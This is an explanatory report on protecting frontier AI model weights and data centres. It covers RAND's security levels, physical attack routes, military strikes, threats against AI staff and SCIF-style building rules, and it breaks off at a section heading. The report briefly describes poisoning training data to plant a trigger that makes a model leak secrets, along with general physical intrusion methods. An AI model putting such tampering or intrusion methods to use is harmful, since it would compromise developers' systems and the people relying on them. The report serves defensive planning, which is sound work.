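# Physical security and risk management for frontier AI: the safeguards, their cost and their priority

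## What the safeguards are and what they protect

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build them in large data centres, and each company has to stop other people from stealing its models, tampering with them or shutting them down. Much of that protection is physical, such as locked doors, guards, searches, tamper-resistant machines, and rules about which employees may enter which rooms. Risk management means deciding which dangers to protect against, what to spend on protection and whether it works. Physical security and risk management used to be a company's private business, but RAND (2024), an American research organisation, argued in *Securing AI Model Weights* that the public now has a stake as well, because future models may pose risks to national security.

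### Weights, accelerators and data centres

The most valuable thing in the building is the file containing a language model's weights, an enormous set of adjustable numbers. During training, a computer feeds the model text, compares its predictions with what came next, and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. After enough repetitions, the weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy can run the model.

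Ordinary processors are too slow to train frontier AI models, so developers use accelerators, which are specialised chips that do huge numbers of multiplications in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs). A data centre houses the accelerators in racks and supplies the electricity, cooling and fast networking that let thousands of them work on one job. After training, the same kind of chip runs the model for its users, which is called inference.

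RAND prioritized protecting weights over every other asset because they are much cheaper to steal than to make. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took an estimated several thousand GPU-years. It reportedly cost $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, not counting data and research. An attacker who has the weights only needs to pay for inference, which RAND put in 2024 at under half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words), and to know the model's architecture, which he may be able to work out from the weights.

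A guarded server room does much more to protect a frontier model's weights than the know-how behind the model. The weights run to terabytes, so copying them takes time and leaves traces, which helps the defender. But Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a valuable technique can leave the company in a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Between 2012 and 2023, such techniques halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months.

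Even the weights are kept in more than one place. RAND listed five settings in which a developer has to protect them: training, research on the trained model, the company's own internal use, service to the public over the internet, and installation at another organisation's site. A vault would suit some of these settings, but not a model that millions of people expect to reach at any hour.

### Why a stolen copy is a lasting loss

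Some developers publish their weights on purpose, and experience with these "open-weight" models is the best guide to what a thief could do. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes such a release as irreversible. A hosting site can take the file down, which deters casual users, but anyone who has already downloaded it can keep it, run it and pass it on. The developer cannot force a fix onto those copies or see what people do with them, and the same limits would apply to a stolen file.

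Theft may also defeat the developer's restrictions on a model. Filters on requests and answers, account monitoring and limits on who may sign up all operate outside the model, so they don't apply to a stolen copy. Other restrictions are built into the weights, chiefly by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. A thief can undo much of that by training the model further on harmful examples, though how easily depends on the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, removing dangerous material from the original training data can be ten times as effective against such retraining as defences added afterwards, but it may also reduce some of the model's useful abilities. Many people who obtain a model also lack the skill or motive to undo its restrictions, but none of these safeguards gives much protection against a capable and motivated thief.

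The loss is permanent, but it arguably shrinks with time. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, stealing a typical model puts a thief months ahead, after which he could have downloaded a similar one for free. This argument is weakest for a model with a newly dangerous ability, because defenders may need those months to prepare. It also assumes that somebody will publish an equivalent model.

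As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights. RAND had earlier counted one leak of a leading model, arguably two, involving Meta and Mistral. The absence of confirmed thefts is weak evidence of safety, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

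### Theft, tampering and outage

Security engineers usually divide their aims into confidentiality, integrity and availability.

Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read or copy something. An employee who walks out with the weights on a drive has breached it. Integrity means that the system is still what its owner believes it to be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of an attacker who poisons a model's training data so that the finished model leaks company secrets when it encounters a trigger. Availability means that authorised people can use the system when they need it. A saboteur who wrecks the cooling in a hall of accelerators has attacked availability.

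These aims can conflict. At the highest level of protection that RAND describes, the developer keeps no backup method for recovering an encryption key. This removes a route for thieves, but a lost key locks the developer out. Staff also may not connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to repair a critical fault in a live service.

The distinction also matters when reading claims about security. RAND built its security levels, set out below, around theft of weights, and left out attacks such as data poisoning that are unlikely to form part of a theft. A company could therefore meet a high level and still be exposed to sabotage. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) covers a wider range of threats. Its building requirements come from the US government's rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, and which rules apply depends on whether a developer is worried only about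 stolen weights and keys, or also about sabotage, stolen know-how or the AI system's own behaviour.

### Where physical security meets cybersecurity

Physical security controls who can reach, see or carry away a thing, while cybersecurity controls which commands and data can pass through computers and networks. An attacker exploits whichever is weaker, and often both. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that gives its owner full remote control of the device it plugs into. Somebody has to get the cable into the room, but after that the attack is ordinary hacking. Hacking can also give an attacker physical access, since the badge reader on a server-room door is itself a computer.

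For this reason RAND warns that spending more on defences against malicious code does not make up for gaps in physical protection or in the handling of staff. Seven of the 38 attack methods in its 2024 catalogue involve unauthorised physical access, including armed break-in and military takeover. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* treats physical security as the foundation for all other protections. This reasoning is sound, because encryption and access controls assume that the machine running them is intact, and a person alone with the machine can tamper with it. However, physical security does not protect against a stolen password.

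Several of the most promising safeguards belong to both fields because they put a security rule into hardware:

- Confidential computing keeps data encrypted or isolated while a chip is processing it, so that even the machine's operator cannot read the weights.
- A secure weight module is a proposed tamper-resistant device that would hold the weights and let them out only in the form of answers.
- A data diode is a link that physically carries data in one direction only. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* combines such links with restricted entry and fixed software, in a design meant for national security and emergency use.

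For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society which security projects mattered most. Confidential computing ranked fourth and a secure weight module eighth. The panel was small, and some of the paper's authors disclose that they work for a security company whose services match several of the paper's other recommendations. But the result for confidential computing agrees with RAND's interviews two years earlier, in which experts overwhelmingly backed the technology, which was not yet ready for production at the time.

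### Barriers and ways of deciding

Risk management is how an organisation selects, funds and checks its safeguards. Suppose an AI company worries that an engineer might copy its model weights. Someone records the danger in a risk register, estimates how likely and how harmful it is, and compares the result with the level of risk the company will accept. If the risk is too high, managers choose and fund safeguards, such as a rule that two people must approve any access to the weights and a hardware cap on outgoing data. An outside team then tests the safeguards by trying to steal the weights. The remaining danger is the residual risk, which an executive must either accept or reduce by paying for more safeguards.

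Taxonomies of AI risk mitigations usually place physical security and risk management in different categories. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025), a project led from MIT, collected 831 measures from 13 documents and sorted them into four categories and 23 subcategories. Physical safeguards fall in the technical category, under "Model & Infrastructure Security", together with cybersecurity. That subcategory holds 32 measures (4% of the total), and the count does not separate physical measures from cybersecurity measures. Risk management has its own subcategory under governance, with 125 measures (15%), and appears in all 13 documents.

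Those numbers do not show which safeguards should take priority. Saeri and colleagues note that frequency of mention need not reflect importance or adoption, and they did not assess cost or effectiveness. Their categories also overlap. Approval by several people, which would be an access control in a data centre, appears among their examples of board oversight. Background checks appear under both infrastructure security and protections against conflicts of interest. Saeri and colleagues also found that "risk management" itself is defined inconsistently, and they cite a 2023 survey by Schuett and colleagues in which 26% of experts answered "I don't know" when asked about enterprise risk management.

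Grouping physical security with risk management is a convenience. Physical security is a set of barriers, while risk management is a way of making decisions that applies equally to model testing or alignment research. Still, it is useful to study them together because physical barriers require early decisions. Bengio and colleagues report that developers could make some security improvements fairly quickly, but that securing facilities and hardware supply chains would likely take years. A company therefore needs to choose its building before its models become dangerous.

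### Five attackers, five levels

Choosing sensible barriers requires some picture of the attacker. The scale in general use comes from RAND, which interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies. It defines five categories of "operational capacity" (OC1 to OC5), each describing the people, time and money behind a single operation, and five matching security levels (SL1 to SL5). The experts rated how feasible each attack method was for each category, from 1 to 5. A defence against a given method generally first appears at the lowest security level whose matching category was rated above 1 for that method.

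The table pairs each level's attacker definition with the physical measures RAND assigned to that level. Each level also includes the measures of the levels below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the attacker definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation | Physical measures at the data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1: amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | The cloud provider's ordinary site security |
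| SL2 | OC2: professionals looking for an easy target | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Guards, entry for authorised people only, a visitor log |
| SL3 | OC3: crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million (insiders have less money but real access) | Guards or locks at all times, sweeps for intruders and hidden devices |
| SL4 | OC4: standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Heavier guarding, a log of all access, no devices near the weights |
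| SL5 | OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, with access built up over decades | Supervised access for everyone, rigorous device inspections, most communication disabled in hardware |

The steps between levels are very uneven, with the attacker's budget rising a hundredfold from OC4 to OC5. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so SL4 protects against routine attacks, while SL5 is for the few targets a state wants most. The levels cover insiders only from SL3 up, and RAND names insiders as one of the biggest risks for a company that has stopped at SL2. The definitions are also worded less confidently at the top. An SL1 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

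The scale is still in use. In July 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended it by giving weights and know-how separate levels, so a developer might aim for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its know-how. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* takes its name from the top level. At least one developer has promised to base its security on RAND's recommendations (quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, 2025). Some developers have committed to protection against the attackers in the SL3 row.

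The security levels remain a rough tool, and RAND said it offered them as benchmarks rather than a complete standard. The scores behind them are a "center of mass" of expert opinion, backed by real examples of most of the individual attacks. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably take help from the national security community.

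## Attackers, routes of attack and recorded incidents

RAND's scale sorts attackers by their resources, but a developer also needs to know what an attacker wants. A spy who wants a model's weights has to reach particular machines and would prefer to leave unnoticed. Someone who wants to shut down a data centre may be able to do it from outside the fence. Attackers have four main goals: to steal weights, to tamper with a model or its hardware, to stop a facility, and to harm the people who work for an AI company.

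### Who wants what, and the access they need

Foreign intelligence services probably have the strongest motive to steal weights, though a rival company or a criminal seeking a ransom might also try. The thief needs access to a machine that handles the weights in readable form, or to an employee or device that can reach one, and then has to get terabytes of data out. A state will usually want to keep the theft secret, which rules out some of the more violent methods.

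A hostile state might instead tamper with a rival's model, for example to plant a hidden behaviour in it or to spy on its users. To do so, it would have to change something such as the training data, the weights or a hardware component, and it could alter the hardware long before it reaches the building. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of US data centres by the think tank American Security Project, reports that operators buy their power distribution units, cooling controllers and fire-suppression controls from a small set of vendors with opaque supply chains. Some tampering needs no physical access. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* cites research which found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model during training stays nearly constant however large the training set is.

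Stopping a facility from operating appeals to the widest range of attackers, from an enemy in wartime to a local opponent of AI, and requires the least access. A saboteur can attack the outside electricity and water supplies that a data centre depends on. The American Security Project reports that hackers linked to the Chinese government spent ten months inside the network of a small Massachusetts electricity and water utility. In 2024 the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. For physical attacks on data centres inside the United States, however, the American Security Project's study considers Americans more likely culprits than foreign agents.

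An attacker who wants to harm staff may only need a home address. Most of the people who have threatened AI employees so far appear to have been angry individuals, but a thief can also use violence against staff. RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where an employee lives and threaten to stab them unless they cooperate, and that states can also threaten the employee's relatives.

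### Seven physical routes

The table lists the seven physical routes in RAND's catalogue of ways to steal weights, each with one of the real examples RAND collected.

| Route | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access | Walks in on a pretext or as a cleaner or repairer, or collects discarded drives from the rubbish | People posing as night janitors put keystroke recorders on computers at Sumitomo Mitsui Bank in London |
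| Planted devices | Leaves a USB stick or similar device where an employee will find it and plug it in | Malware from a device in a car park on a base in the Middle East infected the US Department of Defense in 2008 |
| Devices in other places | Gets at a laptop or phone in a home, hotel or airport | News outlets reported that someone had copied the US commerce secretary's laptop on a trip to China in 2007 |
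| Evasion of entry controls | Hacks or forges the locks, badges, alarms and cameras | Activists gained access to hundreds of thousands of Verkada security cameras |
| Defeat of hardware protection | Opens or disturbs a chip designed to keep its contents secret | "Cold boot" attacks recover encryption keys from memory chips by freezing them |
| Armed break-in | Uses trained people, and violence if necessary, to get past the guards | Robbers incapacitated a guard at a Chicago data centre and stole servers |
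| Military seizure | Takes the building with soldiers | Myanmar's army broke into data centres across the country on the day of the 2021 coup |

An intruder who reaches a machine can usually get the information on it, even if the drive is encrypted. The intruder can install something that records the password when an authorised person next logs in, or that copies the data once the machine has decrypted it. RAND therefore considers encryption insufficient against an attacker with physical access. For the same reason, a cleaner's access matters as much as an engineer's if both can enter the same room.

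RAND argues that a capable adversary can arrange a simple break-in at almost no risk to itself by anonymously hiring local criminals. This contradicts the common assumption that physical attacks are too risky for a serious adversary because an intruder can end up in prison and a distant hacker usually doesn't. Complex operations are riskier. An armed team needs training and equipment, which makes it easier to trace to whoever sent it, and a military seizure would probably provoke serious retaliation. Force therefore makes most sense for an attacker who wants to destroy a facility, or who already controls the territory, as in Myanmar.

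The examples show that each method exists, but they are weaker evidence of how well it would work against a frontier developer. The Chicago robbers overpowered a guard and stole thousands of dollars' worth of equipment in the site's fourth break-in in two years, but nobody has suggested they could have found and decrypted a set of weights. RAND also cites a count in which almost 12% of more than 20,000 publicly reported US data breaches had some physical element, but warns that the source may define "physical" differently. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about ordinary hacking, but their answers about the physical routes varied widely, so RAND's feasibility scores for these routes are among its least certain.

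### The Gladstone AI report

The most alarming claims about sabotage come from a 2025 report by Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI and security. *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, an article by Billy Perrigo in TIME, describes a redacted version. During a year of research, the brothers visited a top US technology company's data centre with former special forces members who specialise in cyberespionage. They also interviewed data centre operators, national security officials and former AI company staff.

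The Harrises concluded that attackers could both steal models from today's leading AI data centres and disable the sites cheaply. They wrote that one method would cost as little as $20,000 and could put a $2 billion facility out of action for six months to a year. Repairs would be slow because China makes most or all of the world's supply of many critical components, and some components have waiting lists of several years. The Harrises expected China to delay shipments further if it believed the United States was close to building a vastly superhuman AI.

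Interviewees also described two real incidents. In one, somebody attacked a leading technology company's AI data centre and stole intellectual property. In the other, an attack on a single component would have taken a similar site offline for months if it had succeeded.

Outsiders can check very little of this. The public version leaves out how the $20,000 attack works, so independent engineers can't judge whether the cost or the length of the outage is realistic. The accounts of the two incidents are second-hand and omit the companies, the dates and the component. It is also unclear whether the stolen property included weights or whether the thief entered the building. A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that could allow theft of weights. The company allegedly left one of them unaddressed for months after someone reported it internally. OpenAI replied that it wasn't clear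 what the claims referred to and that they seemed outdated.

The point about parts is better supported. The American Security Project names Chinese companies that supply circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling equipment to American technology companies. This is evidence of dependence on Chinese suppliers, but it is only a prediction, though a plausible one, that China would use this dependence to stop repairs.

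### Military strikes on data centres

Armies have openly attacked data centres since March 2026, which has provided much better evidence of what such attacks do. In Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a third site, in Bahrain, was damaged. The American Security Project and Help Net Security date the attacks to 1 March, while Flora (2026), in *Data center, non solo energia e acqua*, gives 2 March. The American Security Project says that drones struck all three sites, but Help Net Security attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone, and Flora attributes it to a drone that exploded nearby.

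The strikes damaged equipment and cut the electricity supply. They also set off the fire-suppression systems, and the water caused further damage, according to Mint's *Why are data centres modern wartime targets?*. In September, half a year later, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only at two of the affected sites. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere using backups or data they could still reach. This lends some support to Gladstone AI's estimate that a successful attack could put a site out of operation for six months or more, though the cause here was an air raid in a continuing conflict, not a $20,000 act of sabotage.

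Iran then widened its threats. On 11 March, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards published a list of "legitimate targets" that included Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, and by early April 18 American companies had been threatened in a new list, as Flora recounts. Debris from two drones hit Oracle's offices in Dubai. Iran also threatened a $30 billion data centre in the Emirates that belongs to Stargate, OpenAI's building programme, but Help Net Security reports that no strike took place. In July the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's data centre in Bahrain, but Amazon has never confirmed this.

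In September Russia struck one commercial data centre after another in Ukraine. The Ukrainian digital ministry estimated that about 100,000 households in Kyiv had connection problems. Several television channels went off the air, and one operator, Cosmonova, said that its ruined data centre would not reopen. The war had affected data centres before, on a smaller scale. RTVI's *«Скорбная Data»*, a Russian account of the campaign, mentions a missile that destroyed a reserve government data centre in Kyiv in February 2022.

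Ukraine responded in October with drone attacks on Yandex, a Russian internet company that develops its own AI models. It hit a site at Sasovo on 8 October, then a larger one at Kaluga, and a third at Vladimir on 11 October. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* gives the capacity of the Kaluga site as 63 megawatts and quotes Yandex, via Russian state media, as saying that several of its modules were completely out of operation. On 14 October drones attacked a data centre in the Saratov region belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Mint describes the centre as still under construction, and a senior Sberbank manager said the attack had not affected operations.

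The Yandex strikes are the closest precedent for an attack on a frontier developer's hardware. The three sites housed Yandex's three supercomputers, which run on Nvidia accelerators, and Flora cites a report that two of the supercomputers were at Sasovo. The researcher Oleg Shakirov, quoted in Mitk.am's *Ինչու են տվյալների կենտրոնների վրա Ուկրաինայի կողմից հարվածները իրական խնդիր* (2026), said that nobody really knew the extent of the damage, but it was presumably significant since two of the sites were still offline. He expected replacement to be slow, because Russia has to import most of the equipment despite sanctions and high world demand.

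It is also uncertain whether the computers were the target in every case. The Sasovo data centre shares its grounds with a machine-tool factory that supplies the Russian defence industry, and The Kyiv Independent, in *Russia's largest Yandex data center reportedly hit in drone attack*, could not establish at the time which was the target. Later statements suggest that Ukraine meant to hit data centres. An unnamed senior official told reporters that Ukraine had wanted to show it could answer Russia with the same kind of attack, and President Zelensky said that Ukraine always responds in kind.

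How much a strike disrupts service depends a good deal on whether the owner has capacity elsewhere. A Russian attack on 23 September destroyed the Kyiv data centre used by MiroHost, a web-hosting company, but only about one customer in 20 felt the effects because the company had reserved capacity in Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*). Stokel-Walker adds that the industry's security standards mostly concern people trying to get inside, which doesn't help against an attack from the air.

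An AI developer could follow MiroHost's example only in part. It can easily keep a second copy of its weights in another country, but that gives thieves another place to steal them from. Spare accelerators are far more expensive than spare web servers, and a frontier site is hard to replace at any price. Help Net Security gives power estimates of 295 megawatts for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and 751 megawatts for a site in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI developer Anthropic. The Kaluga data centre could draw 63 megawatts.

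All these strikes so far have taken place in or near war zones, so they are a poor guide to the danger in Texas or Indiana. They are more relevant to the sites that American companies are building abroad. Selling to armed forces may also increase a developer's risk, because it gives an enemy a better excuse to attack, though an enemy may attack without one. The legal scholar Kubo Mačák explained in Mitk.am that, under the Geneva Conventions, a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and its destruction brings a definite military advantage. He thought that running military AI tools in a data centre might meet the first condition.

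### Attacks and threats against staff

At 4:12 a.m. on 10 April 2026, a man threw a petrol bomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. About an hour later, police detained a 20-year-old after a call about a man threatening to burn down another building, according to Dawn's *Suspect arrested after Molotov cocktail attack at OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home* (2026). OpenAI said that nobody was hurt and that there had also been threats at its headquarters (DW, 2026). Prosecutors charged the suspect with attempted murder and attempted arson, and he pleaded not guilty. Officers found a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and investors.

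Days after the petrol bomb attack, a passenger in a passing car appeared to fire a gun towards the same house. Axios' *Sam Altman home attacks spark concern over AI-motivated violence* (2026) also describes an attack on the home of an Indianapolis city councillor who had supported a data centre developer's planning request. He said someone had fired 13 rounds at the house and left a note reading "no data centers".

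On 15 April, a man got into the lobby of Anthropic's San Francisco office by walking in closely behind an employee who had swiped a badge. He showed a guard an envelope with a senior executive's name on it, said the executive was going to be killed, and claimed he needed to warn someone. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives*, which draws on police records, reports that the encounter ended without violence or an arrest. Anthropic said it instructs its security team to calm such situations and not to detain people.

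Nobody was hurt, but the incident is useful evidence because it involved direct access, one of RAND's simplest routes of attack, at a frontier developer's front door. The man, who had no apparent resources, got past the badge reader by following someone through the door, which takes no skill or equipment. A guard stopped him in the lobby, and there is no sign that he was interested in Anthropic's models, but a spy with a more convincing story might have got further.

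The Wall Street Journal saw police records of other threats against Anthropic. A man who had applied for a job there under a false name allegedly threatened employees' children, and later said he did not really want to hurt anyone. In June a customer in Oklahoma wrote that he would come to the office with a pistol to get a refund. Anthropic says it was already tracking several of the people involved in the incidents it reported to police.

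It's hard to tell how fast the danger is growing. Liferaft, which scans the internet for threats on behalf of large corporations, counted a sevenfold rise in online threats against AI executives and data centres between late February and May, followed by a slight fall in June. However, Liferaft sells protection against such threats, and most people who post a threat never act on it. The evidence on attacks against buildings is thinner. The American Security Project says that protesters and anti-AI groups have thrown homemade explosives at generators and other outdoor equipment, but gives no dates, places or details of the damage.

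### Why theft may leave no public trace

The public record for 2026 includes police reports and accounts of burnt-out data centres, but no confirmed physical theft of a frontier model's weights. None of RAND's examples of physical attack involves such weights either. Gladstone AI reports the closest case, in which an unnamed company lost unspecified intellectual property.

Theft is easy to miss and easy to hide. Neighbours can film the fire after a drone strike, but a developer may not notice that a file has been copied, at least for some time, because the original is still there. RAND says that most intrusions by skilled, persistent attackers such as states go undiscovered for years. A developer that does notice a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet and often no duty to report it. The American Security Project says that physical intrusions at US data centres rarely become known because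 reporting is not mandatory. Its evidence that such intrusions happen comes from security firms, as reported in a business magazine.

How strongly a lack of public reports suggests that no thefts occurred depends on how often thefts become public. Suppose, hypothetically, that there have been three thefts, and that each had a one in ten chance of becoming public. The probability that all three stayed secret is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, so the lack of public reports is only weak evidence against them. If each had an even chance of becoming public, the probability would fall to 12.5%, and the lack of reports would be fairly good evidence that the thefts never happened. Nobody knows the true rate for AI companies. RAND's interviewees put it very low for thefts by well-resourced states, but it may be much higher for thefts by ordinary criminals, who would probably try to sell what they had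 stolen or demand a ransom for it.

The same difficulty applies to covert tampering, such as altering a component before delivery. Attacks that are easy to notice are therefore overrepresented among public incidents. A developer that planned its defences from the news of 2026 would spend heavily on protection against drones and petrol bombs, and might neglect the risk of a cleaner installing a keystroke recorder.

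## Protecting the site and the building

To reach a machine holding weights at a well-defended site, an intruder has to get past the fence, cross open ground, enter the building, get through a controlled entrance into the secured zone and open a locked rack. Each of these layers can alert somebody or slow him down. A site needs both, because the guards have to learn that he is there and reach him before he finishes.

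### Why the SL5 Standard starts with construction

The *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft from the SL5 Task Force, describes these layers in enough detail to serve as a worked example. The task force is a non-profit group founded in March 2025. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner lead the group, and both are among the draft's six authors. About 100 people work on the task force's technical side, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements include OpenAI's head of information security and Anthropic's deputy head, though being listed does not imply endorsement.

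The published text is version 0.1, a preliminary draft from March 2026. It has no legal force, and its authors expect to revise it a good deal. They wrote it as an overlay, a set of additions to a large catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST (2026) scheduled Thiergart to present the overlay at a workshop on AI data centres, alongside a RAND talk on a standard for SL3. This suggests official interest but doesn't amount to adoption.

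The draft covers only measures that a developer has to plan years ahead, and buildings are the clearest case. The Task Force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and within six months of deciding to switch. But Jones (2026) reports in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* that an ordinary above-ground data centre takes one and a half to three years to build. Converting a working hall would also be slow, because builders would have to move racks and reseal the walls around every pipe and cable while expensive accelerators stood idle. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, writing about protecting know-how, similarly advise developers that may eventually need level 4 or 5 to start planning their buildings now.

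A developer who builds now has to build to a draft. According to the draft, SL5 may require an updated version of the government rules it borrows. The draft also leaves open how much shielding a rack needs, and whether machines that handle weights need their own racks, rooms or buildings. A sensible compromise would be to settle early whatever is hardest to change, such as the outer shell, the routes for pipes and cables, and the space around the building, and to leave room for upgrading the rest.

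RAND is more optimistic about data centres that only run finished models. It says developers could build its secure inference data centres today with proven technology. These sites would not protect training or research.

### From the fence to the entrance

Some of the most important security decisions come before construction, when the developer chooses the land. Lee (2025), in *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the think tank New America, says that in April 2024 about half of the more than 2,500 US data centres were in Northern Virginia, Northern California and Dallas, where they can respond quickly to users. Developers are now putting training sites in more remote parts of states such as Indiana, Iowa and Wyoming, to be near power plants. Remote land can leave a wide gap between the public road and the building, which lets guards spot a stranger early and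 keeps a car bomb at a distance, but the police may take much longer to arrive. Under the SL5 Standard, developers should think about layered security when they choose a site, because they can't move a finished building away from a road.

The usual perimeter has fences, cameras and vehicle barriers, backed by blast-proof windows and doors that resist forced entry. Jones adds that some operators patrol with drones, driverless vehicles and wheeled robots. A fence only briefly delays someone with a ladder or bolt cutters. It is more useful for detection, because anyone inside it without permission is trespassing and guards can treat every sighting as an alarm. Vehicle barriers provide more delay.

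Perimeters often fail for mundane reasons. The Security Industry Association (2025), a trade body, says that designers often copy specifications from other industries or from older data centres. They mount cameras 18 feet up and expect them to recognise faces, or aim number-plate readers at angles from which they cannot read a plate. Sometimes the perimeter system isn't working when the data centre opens, so the owner relies on temporary measures. The association's members stand to gain from more careful buying, but the faults are specific and easy for an owner to check.

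The controlled area behind the front door contains the lobby, offices and loading dock. Badge readers and receptionists keep strangers out and record who went where. These controls fail when people hold doors open for each other, which is how a man got into Anthropic's lobby in April 2026. Access is harder to control in a shared building. The Security Industry Association describes multi-tenant sites that have to install "reader farms" because the tenants' badge systems don't work together.

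To prevent tailgating, the SL5 Standard specifies a vestibule, or mantrap, at every entrance to and exit from the secured zone. This is a small chamber with two interlocking doors, so the second cannot open until the first has closed. The person inside must prove their identity in more than one way, and sensors check that nobody has followed them in. This works well against opportunists and people using borrowed badges, but it does not stop an authorized employee who means harm, so the Standard adds escorts and a two-person rule. Deliveries are another weak point because a person could hide in a chamber large enough for a rack of accelerators.

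### Inside the secured zone

The rules for the secured zone, which the Standard calls a Red Zone, come from Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705), a 2010 US directive on the rooms where officials and contractors handle especially sensitive intelligence. Such a room is called a "sensitive compartmented information facility" (SCIF).

The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, so that an intruder can't climb over a partition above a false ceiling or crawl under a raised floor. Ducts, pipes and cables must not leave gaps where they pass through, and the walls must muffle sound enough to prevent eavesdropping. The Standard bans windows unless a safety code requires them, in which case they must not open and must be shielded against radio and optical signals. The barrier is meant to delay intruders, and its weakest opening determines how long it can do so. A data centre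 needs far more power and cooling than a meeting room, so it has many more openings that could be badly sealed.

Under these rules, any machine with network access to protected information has to be in a secured zone, even a researcher's computer in a San Francisco office. Staff in the zone would work without windows, wireless devices or video calls. Many researchers would dislike this, and a company that imposed it might lose some of them to a less careful competitor.

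The secured zone must also keep signals from leaking out. Electronic equipment gives off faint radio waves and draws varying amounts of current as it works, and an eavesdropper can sometimes use either to learn what the equipment is processing. TEMPEST is the US government's name for the study of such leaks and the defences against them. The Standard requires radio shielding around the zone and dedicated power conditioning, so that someone measuring the power line outside learns nothing useful. An unfiltered new cable or an open door can undo much of the shielding.

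Probably no one could steal a frontier model's weights by picking up the radio waves its chips emit. TPUXtract, an attack on one of Google's AI chips, recovered a model's layout but not its weights, and it needed a probe held close to a small chip. Lee cites the attack and goes too far in saying that it essentially allows theft of the model. An eavesdropper outside a data centre would receive a far weaker signal, mixed with those of thousands of other machines. An encryption key is a more realistic target than terabytes of weights because it is tiny. Lee wants every AI data centre to have a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues bring in shielding only at levels 4 and 5, which seems more proportionate.

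Sensors must cover every entry point, and motion detectors must cover the space inside. Someone must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the site uses closed storage, where staff lock all secrets in approved containers before they leave, and within five minutes if it uses open storage, where secrets remain accessible outside such containers. A hall of running accelerators looks more like open storage, because the weights have to be in working machines. Even a five-minute response is fast enough only if the remaining barriers hold for longer than that. Guards at nuclear sites calculate these times in detail.

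The local police can't promise to arrive in five minutes. Police1's *Protecting America’s data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion piece by a writer with decades in policing and national security, points out that a dispatcher will send whoever is available. The officer may know nothing about the site or who can authorise entry in an emergency. A developer that wants a five-minute response therefore needs its own guards, and should brief the police in advance.

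The last layer is the rack. An ordinary locked rack slows an intruder slightly and, if it has a sensor, triggers an alert when someone opens the door. For machines that handle the weights directly, the Standard requires shielded racks built to a National Security Agency specification. Network cables carrying these machines' traffic out of the secured zone must run through hardened pipes or alarmed channels, even when the traffic is encrypted. This is stricter than the normal SCIF rule, which covers only unencrypted traffic. These measures don't stop a technician who has a legitimate reason to open the rack, so the Standard also calls for tamper protection in the accelerators themselves.

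The draft is weakest on inspection. The company's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies that the building meets the rules, though the company may be in a hurry to start using the site. The draft lists as an open question whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance. An outside inspector would be more convincing. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach SL5 that would include facility security, which might be one way for the government to help.

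### What ordinary standards leave out

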